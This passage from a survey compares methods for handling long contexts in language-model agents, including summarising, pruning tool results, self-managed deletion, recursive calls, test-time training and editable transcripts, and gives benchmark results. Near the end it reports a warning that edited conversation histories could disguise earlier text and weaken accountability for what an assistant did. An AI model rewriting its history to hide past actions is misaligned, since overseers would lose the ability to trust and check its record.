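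The researchers then tried seven ways of shortening the context. The table gives averages over three benchmarks, with accuracy in percent. The number of tool calls, such as searches and page visits, is a rough measure of the resources used.

| Method | Qwen accuracy | Qwen tool calls | GLM accuracy | GLM tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 54.4 | 16.3 | 51.8 | 20.3 |
| Summarise at a set length | 59.3 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.1 |
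| Summarise every 10 turns | 60.7 | 35.4 | 58.2 | 50.1 |
| Summarise when progress stalls | 59.3 | 34.6 | 60.3 | 44.4 |
| At a set length, drop all tool results but the last | 60.3 | 27.2 | 59.5 | 30.7 |
| Keep only the last three turns' results | 60.1 | 31.2 | 59.9 | 34.9 |
| Keep the last three turns' results and summarise | 62.9 | 33.5 | 60.2 | 34.6 |
| Hand parts of the search to sub-agents | 64.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 45.2 |

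Every method helped, but each also led the models to search more, which probably accounts for much of the gain. Dropping old results was the cheapest method and worked almost as well as summarising. Sub-agents, which return only a summary of what they found, worked best for Qwen and worst for GLM, the weaker of the two models.

When GLM summarised at a set length, its accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 33.8% to 49.0%, but some runs failed in a different way. Only 1.4% ended inconclusively, while 41.6% ended without any answer, usually because they ran out of turns.

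A model's expressions of doubt can also be used to improve accuracy. Xia and colleagues ran each question eight times with the full history, discarded the runs that gave up or ended in doubt, and took the most common remaining answer. Discarding these runs raised Qwen's average accuracy from 64.9% to 69.4% and GLM's from 64.0% to 66.6%. On the benchmark where such runs were rarest, repeated runs with the full history could match or beat the best shortening method for the same number of tool calls.

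### Letting the model delete text

The model can also decide for itself what to remove from its context. In *The Pensieve Paradigm*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3, called StateLM, to do this. StateLM first checks how long a document is and builds a searchable index of it. It then searches for a passage, reads it, writes the key facts in a notebook outside the context, and deletes the passage. It repeats these steps until its notes are enough to answer the question.

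Claude Opus 4.1 provided the training examples. The researchers kept only runs in which it both reached the right answer and deleted text in time. They also trained some versions further by rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong or unfinished ones.

With a 32,000-token window, StateLM-14B answered 84.2% of questions about novels correctly, while the ordinary Qwen3-14B answered 77.9% correctly with a window four times as large. On long chat histories, the scores were 64.4% and 54.1%. The gap was much wider on BrowseComp-Plus, at 51.3% against 5.5%. But those inputs averaged 552,000 tokens and the ordinary model could take in only 128,000, so it never received most of the text.

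When the full text fits in the context window, deleting parts of it can slightly reduce accuracy. With 32,000 tokens of text, Qwen3-4B found a planted sentence every time, while StateLM-4B, working without its search tool, found it 95% of the time. StateLM was also relatively weak on questions about user preferences, probably because its keyword search misses hints worded differently from the question.

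Small models need training to manage their context. When Liu and colleagues gave the ordinary Qwen3-14B the same tools and detailed instructions, it answered no more than 30% of the questions correctly, often because its context overflowed.

Devoto and colleagues tested whether larger models could manage their own context without special training for the tools, which let a model summarise any part of its history and retrieve the original later. They compared this with automatic compaction, which started when the context was 80% full. On 90 questions about US government finances, with a 32,000-token limit, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 56% when it managed its own context and 21% with automatic compaction. The advantage shrank as the limit grew.

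Claude Opus 5.5 edited its context in only 4% of tasks. When the context limit was small, it did worse than with automatic compaction. When the software warned it that the context was nearly full, it usually answered immediately instead of making room to continue.

Other models shortened their context too soon. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly waited until the context was nearly full when told to, but otherwise compacted much earlier. Without the instruction, they scored about 8 points lower than with automatic compaction at context limits of 128,000 tokens or more. This suggests that shortening the context can reduce accuracy when there is still plenty of room.

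### Running a program over the text

Summarizing and searching rely on most of the text being unimportant. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) presents a method for tasks where nearly every line matters. The software stores the whole prompt as a variable in a programming environment and gives the main model only basic facts about it, such as its length and first few words. The model writes code that inspects the text, splits it up and calls a language model on each piece, in a loop if necessary. The code saves the results in other variables, and the main model receives only a short excerpt of anything the code prints. The process ends when the code stores a final answer.

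Comparing every pair among 1,000 entries takes 499,500 comparisons. A summary written beforehand can't keep all the details those comparisons need, but a program can loop through the pairs and send each one to a model without filling the main model's context.

The table gives GPT-5's scores, with the average cost per question where the study reports it. The file-search column is for OpenCode, a coding agent that reads the input from files.

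| Task | Input tokens | Full prompt | Compaction | File search | Recursive calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($1.31) | 64.0 | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| Research in 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 ($0.57) | 94.0 | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| Classify entries and combine the results | 131,000 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 52.0 | 56.0 ($0.43) |
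| Compare pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 0.1 ($0.13) | 4.8 | 58.0 ($0.33) |

The full prompt did badly on the first two tasks partly because the input often exceeded GPT-5's window. File search did slightly better than recursive calls on both, so finding a few passages doesn't require recursion. Recursion clearly won at comparing pairs, for about twice the cost of the full prompt. The input for that task fit easily in the window, so missing text doesn't explain why the full prompt failed. However, the test had only 20 questions, and the comparison with compaction was uneven because GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries while the larger GPT-5-mini handled the recursive calls.

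Letting the called models make further calls raised the score on pairs to 76.0 with three levels. But *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that recursion can lead models to make redundant calls, with long delays and a steep rise in token use.

### Learning the context into the weights

A model can also absorb a long text by changing its weights as it reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, call their method TTT-E2E. The model can attend only to the last 8,000 tokens. It reads the text in blocks of 1,000 tokens, and after each block it adjusts its weights to predict that block better:

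$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t \in \text{block } i}\nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

Here $W_i$ denotes the weights after block $i$, $b$ is the number of tokens in a block, $\ell_t$ measures how badly the model predicted token $t$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. A text of 128,000 tokens leads to 128 updates. The updates change only some of the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network. Extra layers that stay fixed help protect what the model had already learned.

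An ordinary model is not prepared for such updates, so the researchers simulated the reading process during the original training and chose starting weights that would predict well after the updates.

In tests on models with 3 billion weights, the method predicted text at least as well as full attention on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. According to NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory*, it was 2.7 times faster at that length and 35 times faster at 2 million tokens. Training on short texts took 3.4 times as long as usual.

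Good average predictions don't show that a model can recall a room number it read once, 100,000 tokens earlier. NVIDIA compares the method to a person's general understanding, and retrieval to a notepad that remains useful when details matter. The method is more promising for picking up the style and patterns of a long text than for looking up facts. It also makes corrections harder, because once Monday's invitation has changed the weights, software has no separate entry to delete.

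*Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) has the model select relevant passages and then trains it on them, so the result again depends on choosing the right text.

### Editing the conversation instead of correcting it

Users often know which part of a conversation is out of date. In an ordinary chat, they can only add a correction, which leaves the old version in the context, or branch off from an earlier message. Barry and Hines (2026), in *Mutable Transcripts*, propose letting users change the conversation history. The user types a request such as "Change my question about GDP to reflect the year 2022", and a model rewrites the whole conversation to match, including the assistant's earlier replies. If an employee used this to change Room A to Room B, later answers could no longer draw on Room A.

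Seventeen people, 15 of them technology professionals, tried both this and an ordinary chat on three tasks. They found the edited conversations clearer and easier to correct, and were more confident that the assistant would follow the change. In a set of sample conversations, editing cut the average length from 581 tokens to 238. In the ordinary versions, an average of 71.4% of the tokens were obsolete.

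The study measured what users thought of the conversations, not whether later answers were more accurate. The conversations were also very short. Rewriting a long one would be slow and expensive because the model has to write out every message again. The model could also introduce errors into parts the user never meant to change. Barry and Hines warn that attackers could use such edits to disguise earlier text, and that a changing history makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for what the assistant did.

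### Texts that don't divide well

Most of these methods have the model read a text in pieces, which works only if the pieces make sense on their own. *Lost in Decomposition* (Guo, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested several such methods on different datasets and found that success on one did not reliably carry over to others. The methods did worse on documents whose parts depend strongly on each other, because splitting the text hid those connections. For example, a contract may define "Trademarks" far from the clause that uses the word.

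Their remedy, CoDaR, requires no training. It estimates how strongly the parts of a document depend on each other and uses this to decide when to apply a splitting method. If a document has many such dependencies and fits in the context window, a capable model will probably do better with the complete text.
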